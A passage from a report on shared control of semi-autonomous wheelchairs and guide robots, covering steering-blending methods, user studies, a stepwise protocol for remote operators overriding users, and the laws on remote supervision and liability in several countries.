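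Changing the weight does not help much. If the chair needs to turn at least 25 degrees to clear the pillar, every value of a between about 0.1 and 0.9 produces a collision, so blending is safe here only when one side has nearly all the control.

*Semi-Autonomous Mobility verses Semi-Mobile Autonomy* (Miller, 1999) describes a 1990s wheelchair with a knob that let the user adjust the balance between the joystick and the chair's obstacle avoidance. Obstacle avoidance took priority at one end of the dial, the joystick took priority at the other, and in between the chair averaged the two. Averaging helped in narrow doorways, where the chair lined itself up but stopped just short, and the user could nudge it through with the joystick. Among several separate obstacles, however, the chair could head slowly into one of them because it had chosen left and the user right. The best setting also changed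 from place to place, so users had to keep turning the knob, even though the system was meant to give them less to do.

To let an operator steer by blending, engineers can replace u_auto with the operator's command. Setting a = 1 then gives the operator full control. But a remote operator sees a delayed picture, which makes the opposite-sides problem more likely. If the user has already moved left by the time the operator's "right" arrives, the average of the two commands may steer the chair toward whatever both were trying to avoid. The chair's own collision check would have to come after the blending. It would then often stop the chair, which most of the care-home residents liked less than having it steered.

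### Making the smallest safe change

Another method changes the user's command only if it is unsafe. The software works out which commands are safe and picks the one closest to the user's command, u_user. This is the safe command u that minimizes |u − u_user|.

With the same pillar, any course at least 25 degrees to the left or right is safe. If the user steers 30 degrees left, the chair follows that course exactly, even if the controller would otherwise have gone right. If she steers 10 degrees left, the chair turns her a further 15 degrees, to 25 degrees left. Passing on the right would require a turn of 35 degrees. At one metre per second, the 15-degree turn changes her velocity by about 0.26 metres per second, while a stop would change it by one metre per second. By this measure, steering is also the milder intervention.

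If she steers straight at the pillar, left and right are equally close to the direction she chose, so the software needs a tie-breaking rule. Otherwise a little sensor noise could make the chair twitch from side to side. A more serious weakness is that the method uses only the direction she wants now, so it might hold her in a corner facing the pharmacy when the way there is behind her. That is a good moment for an operator to speak up, since the chair has no information about where the corridor leads.

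*A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, presented at a robotics conference in 2026, describes a version of this method called REACT. Loke, Goh and colleagues chose the method partly because earlier blending systems could deadlock or behave unpredictably when the software could not reliably infer what the user wanted. REACT runs on top of LUCI, a commercial add-on for powered wheelchairs that divides the surroundings into eight zones and limits the chair's speed towards obstacles and drop-offs. REACT adds steering, but only when the user's command exceeds the limit and the limit is low enough to slow the chair substantially. It then scores 21 directions within 60 degrees either side of the user's for safety and closeness to the user's direction, and takes the best, never driving faster than the user asked.

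The word "minimal" in the title is a better description of when REACT intervenes than of how far it turns the chair. In the published scoring, a direction loses 50 points for each radian (about 57 degrees) away from the user's, and gains 1.25 points for each percentage point of permitted speed. A direction 20 degrees away with a speed limit of 40% scores about 33, while one 50 degrees away with a limit of 80% scores about 56, so REACT chooses the second. Loke and colleagues acknowledge that these weights can redirect the chair more aggressively.

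Four wheelchair users tried the system in a hospital, and three of them completed several driving sessions. The researchers counted collisions, drop-offs and the times an experimenter had to press the emergency stop.

| User | No assistance | Speed limits only | Speed limits and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 65, with ALS, joystick | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Man, 64, spinal cord injury, steering by breath | 16 | 9 | 3 |
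| Man, 29, cerebral palsy, impaired sight and hearing, joystick | 33 | 4 | 7 |

Steering helped the second man most, but the third man had slightly fewer incidents with speed limits alone. The third man rated his performance and confidence highest with steering, yet thought he would drive that way less often in his own surroundings. Loke and colleagues suggest that frequent changes of direction disoriented him because he could not see the reason for them, and he later preferred a gentler setting. These results show how much users can differ, but three people are too few to show which method is better.

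The assistance also gave some users more options. The 29-year-old and the fourth participant, who had completed only one driving session, both chose to drive up a van ramp, which their carers normally do for them. Both said they felt confident doing this only with the assistance on.

An operator can use the smallest-change method without steering. The operator marks the crowded middle of the ramp as closed or lowers the speed limit there, and the chair follows the woman's commands as closely as the new limits allow. If she pushes the joystick towards the closed middle, the chair stays by the handrail. An instruction to close an area is usually still right if it arrives a quarter of a second late, but a steering command such as "left a bit" may not be. If the operator must take over steering, the same software can look for the safe command closest to the operator's, which gives some protection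 against the operator's mistakes as well as the user's. No published trial with a remote operator has tested either use, so how well they would work is a guess. When closing an area, the operator should check that the chair can still reach the pharmacy.

### When the user pushes back

A user who resists a correction may be confused, or may have seen something that the machine or the operator missed. In 1999 Miller noticed that users pushed the joystick forward harder and harder when their wheelchair stalled in a doorway, but moved it almost at random when obstacles boxed them in. He planned to have the chair detect these patterns and give the joystick priority until the chair was clear.

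Falqueto, Antonucci and colleagues (2023), in *Humanising robot-assisted navigation*, interpret resistance similarly in a walking frame for people with mild cognitive problems. The user pushes the frame and sets the pace, and motors can turn its front wheels. Software compares her movement with how people normally walk through that part of the building, such as turning left at a junction. The more her movement differs from this, the harder the motors steer. If she forces her way against them, the guidance switches off for a set time, on the assumption that she understands the situation better. The guidance stays on near dangers such as staircases.

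Sixteen adults without impairments compared this frame with one that pulled them towards an ideal path, and all preferred the new one. 12.5% thought it was obvious that the new frame was deciding the path, compared with 87.5% for the older method. The participants were aged 21 to 50 and came from the university that built the frame, so its intended users might respond differently. The questionnaire also did not cover the moment when the frame gave way.

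Some of the people who most need these machines cannot reliably signal an objection by force. A user with weak hands cannot push hard, and one with a muscle spasm may push hard without meaning to. The REACT wheelchair let users object with a button or switch placed within their reach. They could turn the steering on and off themselves, or choose an opt-out that suspended it for thirty seconds.

The automatic return matters because the only high-speed crashes that Miller knew of with his chair happened after users had switched off obstacle avoidance to escape from a tight spot and forgotten to switch it back on. They drove at a pillar, trusting the chair to go round it.

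If the user pushes hard or presses an "off" button, the operator could treat this as a refusal, end the override at once and ask what she has seen. But if her route leads towards a bystander or a hole she does not know about, the operator should keep the override and tell her why.

### Stop here, or carry on to somewhere safer?

Stopping can itself be dangerous, so the operator also has to consider where to stop the robot. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* describes a dog that has stopped for a car halfway across a road. Once the car is no longer a threat, the handler lets the dog continue to the far kerb rather than waiting in the road to discuss what happened.

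Operators can make their decision before the user enters a place where she could not safely wait, such as a road, a steep slope or a lift doorway. Once she is in such a place, they should compare the danger of going on with the danger of stopping. Suppose a wheelchair is four metres across a six-metre service road, travelling at one metre per second, and the operator sees a van that will arrive in five seconds. The wheelchair needs about three more seconds to clear the road. If the operator stops it, the user's safety depends on the van driver noticing her. If the van were one second away, only the on-board safety function could help.

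Reversing is seldom a good compromise. Loke and colleagues point out that driving backwards with an obstructed view makes the software more likely to intervene, and so more likely to conflict with the user. On the ramp, reversing would also back the chair into the people behind it.

The hardest case is a wheelchair user who has pressed the stop button in the middle of the road. Moving her would override her choice, and she may have pressed it because her scarf is caught in a wheel. If there is time, the operator should ask, "May I take you to the kerb?" If a vehicle is coming and she does not answer, the operator should check for anything trapped and then move the chair the shortest distance out of the vehicle's path. A guide robot that stops when its user lets go cannot pull her along, so the operator can only tell her which way the nearer kerb is, and should do so even if a rule normally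 requires silence.

Once the user is somewhere safe, the operator no longer has a reason to override her choices. She again decides where to go next, even if the safe place is on the wrong side of the road.

### A sequence for operators

These practices suggest seven steps: inform, ask, warn, override, explain, return control and record. Nobody has tested the whole sequence. An operator will seldom need every step. For example, if the woman chooses the lift as soon as she hears about the crowd, the operator doesn't need to override her choice.

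The operator should start by informing the user, because this may settle the matter with almost no burden on her. Aira's descriptions of junctions are a good model because they give callers facts they can use. An operator who says "There are about ten people with trolleys on the ramp, and the lift is free" gives the user more information than one who says "please be careful".

The operator's next step is to ask, because only the woman knows why she wants the pharmacy. In the IRIS Center's *Events Outside of the Classroom*, a person guiding a student with a visual impairment likewise asks whether the student would like help before touching the back of the student's hand. A remote operator who turns the chair before asking is in effect grabbing the woman by the arm.

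The operator should warn the user of the possible harm and say what they will do about it, for instance, "A trolley could hit your hip. If the top of the ramp is blocked, I'll stop you just before it." The user can then object before the operator acts, and the stop will not surprise them. The suitcase robot gives a simpler warning by vibrating just before it turns.

If an override is still necessary and the chance of harm is above the threshold, the operator should first rule out the options that would not prevent the harm. Slowing the chair, for example, does little good if a runaway trolley is about to hit it. The operator should then choose the remaining option that changes the user's choices the least and for the shortest time.

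The explanation should begin at the same time as the override. It should make clear that a person has intervened, why, and when the user will regain control. Otherwise she may think the chair is faulty or that she has made a mistake, and a user with poor sight may lose track of where she is.

Control should return to the user automatically, with an announcement, when the hazard has passed or after a short fixed time, so that neither the operator nor the user has to remember the handover. An operator who wants to keep control for longer should have to make a new decision to do so. Given what happened to the users of Miller's chair, the announcement should list the safety functions that are on.

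The record should include what the user wanted, what the operator could see, any steps the operator skipped and how the user responded. Given the disagreements in Charlotte, it would also be sensible for several people, including someone who uses a wheelchair, to review each doubtful override.

| Step | Skip it if | If the user refuses or objects | If the user does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | There is no time, or she needs to listen for traffic | Stop talking, unless the danger is serious | Show the message on the screen too |
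| Ask | There is no time, or only one safe option is left | Follow her choice, after a warning if the danger is serious | Ask again in another way; do not treat silence as a yes |
| Warn | The harm would come before she could respond | Let her go on if only she is at risk and she understands; otherwise override | Slow the chair, and stop it in a safe place if the danger is serious |
| Override | She has changed her plan, or the risk is below the threshold | Release her, unless a bystander is at risk, she does not know the danger or she cannot decide | Keep it short and send someone to her |
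| Explain | Never, but wait until any immediate danger is over | Listen, and release her if the operator was wrong | Repeat it on the screen or through staff |
| Return control | The danger remains, or she is unable to decide | Let the chair drive if she prefers | Keep the chair in a safe place until staff arrive |
| Record | Never after an override | Add her account to the operator's | Enter her wishes as unknown |

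Operators will probably have the most trouble when a passenger does not reply, because the passenger may be deaf, asleep, unwell or unwilling to talk. Before the chair moves, company staff can ask each passenger to answer a test message, by voice or with a button, so that they can identify those who cannot hear it and arrange another signal. If a passenger later does not reply, the operator will have better reason to suspect that something is wrong.

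## What does the law require of operators?

Most laws on remotely supervised vehicles and robots require that someone be able to stop the machine, but have no rule for when that person may do so against the user's wishes. Disability and air-travel law gives users some say over their journeys, though its drafters did not have remote operators in mind. If an operator holds the woman with the bad hip at the top of the ramp after she has heard about the crowd and said she wants to go on, a court would probably decide her case under much older law on confinement and negligence.

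### The user's right to choose her own way

Under Article 20 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, governments must help disabled people move around as independently as possible, "in the manner and at the time of their choice". Read literally, this covers a disabled robot user's choice of route, destination and departure time. But the article places the duty on governments and does not mention supervision or danger. In most countries, the user could not sue an operator under it. The European Union, Britain, Japan and Singapore have joined the convention. The United States signed it in 2009 but has not ratified it.

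American rules for airlines are more specific. Under Part 382 of the federal aviation regulations, an airline must help a disabled passenger through the terminal if she asks. It cannot make her accept a service she has not requested, so she may refuse a self-driving chair. The airline also cannot restrict her movement within the terminal in ways it does not restrict other passengers, unless the regulations make an exception.

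Suppose an airline's contractor holds a passenger's semi-autonomous wheelchair at the ramp while passengers with luggage trolleys walk past. She could argue that this restriction denies her equal treatment. The airline might reply that it stopped its own chair and not her, but that is a weak answer to someone who cannot walk down the ramp. If staff closed the ramp to everybody, she would have no complaint under this rule, because it guarantees equal treatment rather than free choice.

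The same regulations require a stop at a toilet on the way if the passenger asks and it causes no unreasonable delay, but they do not require a stop at a shop. An airline whose chairs could not stop before the gate would still have to send staff to help with a toilet stop. The airline also may not leave a passenger who is not independently mobile unattended in a wheelchair for more than 30 minutes, unless she agrees. It is unclear whether someone watching on a screen counts as attending her, or whether choosing a gate from a menu counts as being independently mobile.

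In the European Union, Regulation 1107/2006 makes the company that runs the airport responsible for getting passengers with reduced mobility to their flights, and to a toilet if needed. The preamble mentions their freedom of choice, but the regulation's list of services does not include shopping. An airport that replaces attendants with self-driving chairs keeps this responsibility. If an operator holds the woman at the ramp until boarding closes, the airport has probably failed in its duty, even if holding her was sensible for the first few minutes.

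### Supervising wheelchairs and guide robots

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can override their output, or stop them with a button that leaves them in a safe state. The article is about control over software, such as when an operator stops a semi-autonomous wheelchair that is about to drive into a glass door. But if the wheelchair is heading for a ramp because its user chose the ramp, an operator who stops it is overriding the user, and Article 14 has no test for that.

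Article 14 does not apply yet, and it may never apply to most guide robots. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the new start dates for the duties: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products as safety components. According to the same summary, AI in machinery needs to meet only machinery safety law. That would exempt most guide robots from Article 14.

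Robotaxis were already largely outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act because road vehicles have their own approval rules. A wheelchair sold as a medical device could still come under Article 14, but only if an outside body has to assess it. EU law normally lets makers of powered wheelchairs assess their own devices.

The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is therefore more important for these machines. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Responsible Service Robots* (van der Schoor, El Miri and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots for public services in Brussels. The regulation excludes approved road vehicles but does not list wheelchairs or guide robots among its exclusions. A wheelchair that is also a medical device has to meet machinery requirements where these are more specific than medical device law, so the rules on remote supervisors probably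 apply to it.

These rules allow a remote supervisor only to start a self-driving machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's movement and surroundings, directly or indirectly, and must receive an alert about any danger that requires intervention. Fleet software that shows only a chair's location and battery level would probably not be enough. The machine must not run when the supervisory function is off.

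An operator could therefore hold the woman's chair or bring it back to the level floor, but could not send it to the lift just because the lift seemed a better choice. None of the laws on remote robotaxi staff limits overrides so tightly. The limit also rules out some help users might want. If the woman could not work the screen and asked to go to the lift, the operator could not use this function to send her there.

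The chair must also keep performing its own safety functions whatever the supervisor orders, so an operator could not send it through a crowd that its sensors had detected.

As van der Schoor and colleagues point out, the regulation is not specific about when and how people should oversee a machine. It is fairly precise about what a supervisor can do, but less so about when the supervisor should act. The supervision rules do not state how likely a danger must be before it "requires" intervention, or whether the user's acceptance of the risk matters. ISO 13482, an international safety standard for robots that carry people, does not fill this gap. It covers slopes, steps and wet ground, but not dense crowds.

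The European Union gives riders much more authority over machines that lift people. As a general rule, people on a lifting platform must have controls for moving it up and down, and those controls take priority over all others except the emergency stop. The drafters did not extend this rule to machines that carry people along the ground. If they had, an operator could stop the woman's wheelchair in an emergency but could not override her steering.

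Another provision, which may apply to guide robots, allows a machine controlled by a person on foot to move only while that person keeps acting on the control. The Tokyo suitcase robot works in much the same way, moving only while someone is touching its handle. If a court counted a blind user as the person in control, the law would require designers to let her stop the robot by letting go, rather than leaving that choice to them. But a court might well decide that she is not in control, because the robot finds its own way.

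Traffic law also applies on the street. Belgian law originally required every moving vehicle to have a driver, but a 2018 decree described by van der Schoor and colleagues lets the transport minister grant temporary exemptions for trials. Japan has had a permanent system since April 2023, which allows small remotely operated machines on pavements at up to 6 km/h if the company notifies the authorities beforehand. Each machine must have an emergency stop device. The law treats these machines much like pedestrians, but does not settle whether a person riding in one can refuse an operator's command.

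### Remote staff for robotaxis

California has some of the most detailed rules for remote staff. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced their approval in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the requirements for operators, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends them to commercial service.

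Every operator, including one who only gives advice, must be able to immobilise the vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop in its current path. This power is stronger than the advice several robotaxi companies had described to Senator Markey, which the vehicle could reject. The rules do not specify when an operator should use this power, and a stop in the current path may leave the passenger in the middle of a lane.

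The rules are stricter about steering than about changing a passenger's destination. The DMV's definition of driving excludes choosing destinations and points along the way, and a remote assistant may give the vehicle "revised goals". An operator who changed a passenger's destination, as Tesla's operators can, would therefore count as a remote assistant and would need training, certification for that type of request and a valid driving licence.

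An operator who steered the same car at walking pace would count as a remote driver. Remote drivers also need a state permit and a licence held for at least three years. They must have no more than one penalty point, no at-fault crash that injured someone, and no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. These conditions make sense for road safety, because bad steering can kill someone. But changing the destination usually overrides the passenger's choices more than steering the car does.

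The California DMV defines a passenger as someone who may summon a vehicle or enter a destination but has no role in operating it. The requirements for remote staff do not oblige them to consult the passenger before changing that destination. Companies testing driverless passenger vehicles must provide a two-way link for emergencies and breakdowns, but the clause sets no time limit for answering passengers. Since 1 July 2026, however, companies applying for or renewing a driverless testing permit have had to certify that staff will answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco power cut, emergency dispatchers had spent far longer on hold.

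Officials can also require an override. They can mark an area that a company's whole fleet must leave or avoid, and operators must be able to move a vehicle as officials at the scene direct. If a passenger lives inside the area, the vehicle cannot take her home until the order ends. The main purpose is presumably to keep people out of the way of an emergency, so the order applies even if she would accept the danger.

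Since 2021, German law has required a qualified person to provide "technical supervision" of driverless vehicles. This person must be able to deactivate the vehicle and to approve a manoeuvre when the vehicle cannot continue by itself. The vehicle must not carry out an instruction that would endanger people. If it enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay. This duty to talk to passengers is stronger than California's, but it starts only once the car is stopping or has stopped. The supervisor does not have to ask passengers before approving a detour.

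The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles give passengers a way to request a stop, which few other texts do. This protects a passenger's choice to end the ride, but not her choice of where to go.

In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for licensed companies to oversee journeys in which nobody on board is in charge. The Act calls the company, rather than its employee, the operator. The government must aim to give the company general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey, but the licensing sections do not define "problem". A passenger fainting is clearly a problem, but it is less clear what the company should do when a passenger wants to get out on a fast road without a pavement.

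No company can get such a licence yet. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. TransportXtra's *Self-driving technology framework consultation launched* reported that the government planned a further consultation for late 2026.

A separate permit scheme for passenger services has been in force since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). Before granting a permit, officials must consider whether the service would help people learn how to serve older and disabled passengers. Permit holders must publish reports on how they meet these passengers' needs. Those reports would be a good place for permit holders to disclose how often operators redirect people, but the Act does not require them to.

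Japan's system for driverless road vehicles requires a permit and a supervisor, who may be on board or in a remote control room. If the remote monitoring equipment stops working, the supervisor must end the automated journey immediately. As under the EU machinery rules, a passenger must stop when supervision is lost, even if she wants to continue.

An international regulation on driverless vehicles will eventually connect some of these national systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted it in June 2026. Countries have six months after the official notification to object, so the regulation was not yet in force in early December. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks such regulations, it covers cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles but has no category for wheelchairs.

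The regulation is also vague about operators. It refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination", according to a proposal to amend it summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Under the proposal, the regulation would define remote monitoring, assistance and intervention separately. Regulators would need these definitions before they could agree on when each is allowed.

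The United States has no federal law written for these operators. Senator Markey's office (2026) announced in March that he would soon introduce a bill on where operators may work, how much latency is acceptable, what qualifications they need and what companies must report. The announcement does not mention a passenger's right to refuse an intervention. Mandatory reports might still help passengers if they showed how often operators stop or redirect a vehicle with somebody inside.

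### Liability for stopping and for failing to stop

Under English common law, confining someone without lawful justification is false imprisonment, even if it lasts only a few minutes and causes no injury. The confinement has to be complete. In *Bird v Jones* (1845), a man wanted to walk along part of Hammersmith Bridge that organisers had fenced off for regatta spectators. Police would not let him go forward, but he was free to turn back and cross on the other side, so the court held that this was not imprisonment.

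By the same reasoning, an operator who closes the ramp to a passenger who can walk away is not imprisoning her. Stopping a chair that its user cannot leave probably is imprisonment, unless the operator has a defence. A court would probably accept a stop of a few seconds to prevent an imminent injury, such as a fall into the hole in the ramp. A twenty-minute stop after the user had understood the danger would be much harder to defend.

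The company could argue that it had only declined to carry her further. In *Herd v Weardale Steel* (1915), a miner who thought his work unsafe asked to leave the pit before the end of his shift. His employer made him wait about twenty minutes after the lift became available. The House of Lords held that this was not false imprisonment, because he had gone down on the understanding that the employer would bring him up when the shift ended. An airport would have a similar argument if it told passengers beforehand that its chairs avoid crowded ramps. The argument would be weaker if nobody had told the woman, or if she asked for help getting out of the chair and nobody came.

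English law seldom holds people liable for failing to rescue a stranger. But a company that has undertaken to watch over a journey is probably liable for negligence if its operator sees the hole in the ramp, has time to stop the chair and does nothing.

An operator's legal position is better if the user knew the risk and accepted it. In *Tomlinson v Congleton Borough Council* (2003), an 18-year-old broke his neck diving into a shallow lake where the council had banned swimming. The House of Lords rejected his claim. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that there is a duty to protect people from obvious risks only if they lack capacity or have not made a genuine, informed choice, which is close to soft paternalism. But the young man dived in himself, whereas a wheelchair company's machine does the driving, and the company remains responsible for how well it drives.

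Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business cannot exclude liability for injuring a customer through negligence, and the customer's agreement to a term that tries to do so does not by itself show that she accepted the risk. A record of a specific warning and the customer's answer would be better evidence of an informed choice than a ticked box.

Even so, an injury usually costs the company more than an unnecessary stop. In 1997 the English Court of Appeal suggested about £500 in damages as a starting point for the first hour of wrongful detention by the police. Suppose a wrongful stop at the ramp also costs the company £500, but only one stopped passenger in ten makes a claim, so the average cost is £50 per stop. Suppose too that every injured passenger claims successfully, each injury costs £50,000, and a stop prevents 80% of injuries. A company that cares only about payouts should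 then stop the chair whenever the chance of injury exceeds 50 / (0.8 × 50,000), or 0.125%. The threshold calculated earlier for the woman who knew about the crowd was 10%, eighty times higher.

Other liability rules also cover injuries but not interference with a person's travel choices. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective software, including medically recognised psychological harm. It gives no compensation for a missed visit to a pharmacy. The California DMV requires companies to show that they can pay for injuries, deaths and property damage from collisions, but not for wrongful detention or redirection.

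Operators face some pressure not to stop people too often, including possible claims from anyone injured by a stop. In California, companies must report driverless vehicles that become immobilised on the road. Since July 2026, police there have been able to issue a notice for an alleged traffic violation, and Inside Global Tech reports that the company has 72 hours to respond. These rules mainly discourage stops that obstruct traffic, so they would do little for someone an operator stopped needlessly in a quiet car park.

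California used to require companies to report every time a test driver switched off the automation, including as a precaution. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department dropped this requirement because the figures gave no meaningful insight into safety, and that it now collects reports of system failures instead. This is a reasonable way to find faulty vehicles, but it leaves less evidence about people who step in too soon. Liability probably encourages unnecessary stops, at least where the user cannot easily complain, but no published figures show how many.

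### May an operator override an informed user who risks only herself?

The supervision duties in the table apply whether or not the user understands a danger and has accepted it. The last column shows what comes closest to protecting her choice.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who supervises | What the operator must be able to do | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN disability convention, Article 20 | In force, but not in the US | No rule | No rule | Mobility in the manner and at the time she chooses |
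| US airline rules, Part 382 | In force | Airline or contractor | Assist on request; no rule on remote control | No special restrictions on her movement in the terminal |
| EU air-passenger assistance | In force | Airport or contractor | Get her to the flight and to a toilet | General reference to freedom of choice |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Starts in 2027 or 2028; probably not for these machines | People assigned to oversee the system | Override its output or stop it | No rule |
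| European Union machinery law | Starts on 20 January 2027 | Remote supervisor | Start, stop or move to safety, and nothing else | Rider's controls take priority only on lifting machines |
| German law on driverless vehicles | In force | Technical supervisor | Approve manoeuvres, deactivate, contact passengers | No rule |
| UK Parliament's 2024 Act | Operator licensing not yet in operation | Licensed company | Detect and respond to problems | No rule in the licensing sections |
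| California DMV rules | Approved in April 2026 | Remote assistant or remote driver | Immobilise and stop; follow officials' instructions | She may enter a destination |
| Japanese law on driverless vehicles | In force | Supervisor on board or remote | End the journey if monitoring fails | No rule |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Adopted, not yet in force | Remote roles mostly undefined | Only "remote termination" defined | Remote overrides not defined |

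A law that requires a stop button does not necessarily authorise every use of it. An operator who uses the button to hold an informed user against her will therefore needs a justification other than that law.

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows a carer to restrain someone only if that person cannot make the decision themselves, the carer reasonably believes restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and the restraint is proportionate. An operator could probably rely on the Act to hold the chair of the confused man who is heading for the exit to collect his grown-up daughter from school. But an unwise decision does not by itself show that someone lacks capacity, so the Act would not cover restraining the woman who knows about the crowd, or the one who wants to watch the storm from the harbour wall.

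The company could still refuse to take its chair along the wall, preferably before the trip. Turning the chair inland over the passenger's objections would be legally riskier, because she would be unable to get out while it carried her somewhere she had refused to go. If the detour was only ten metres, a court might award her too little to make suing worthwhile.
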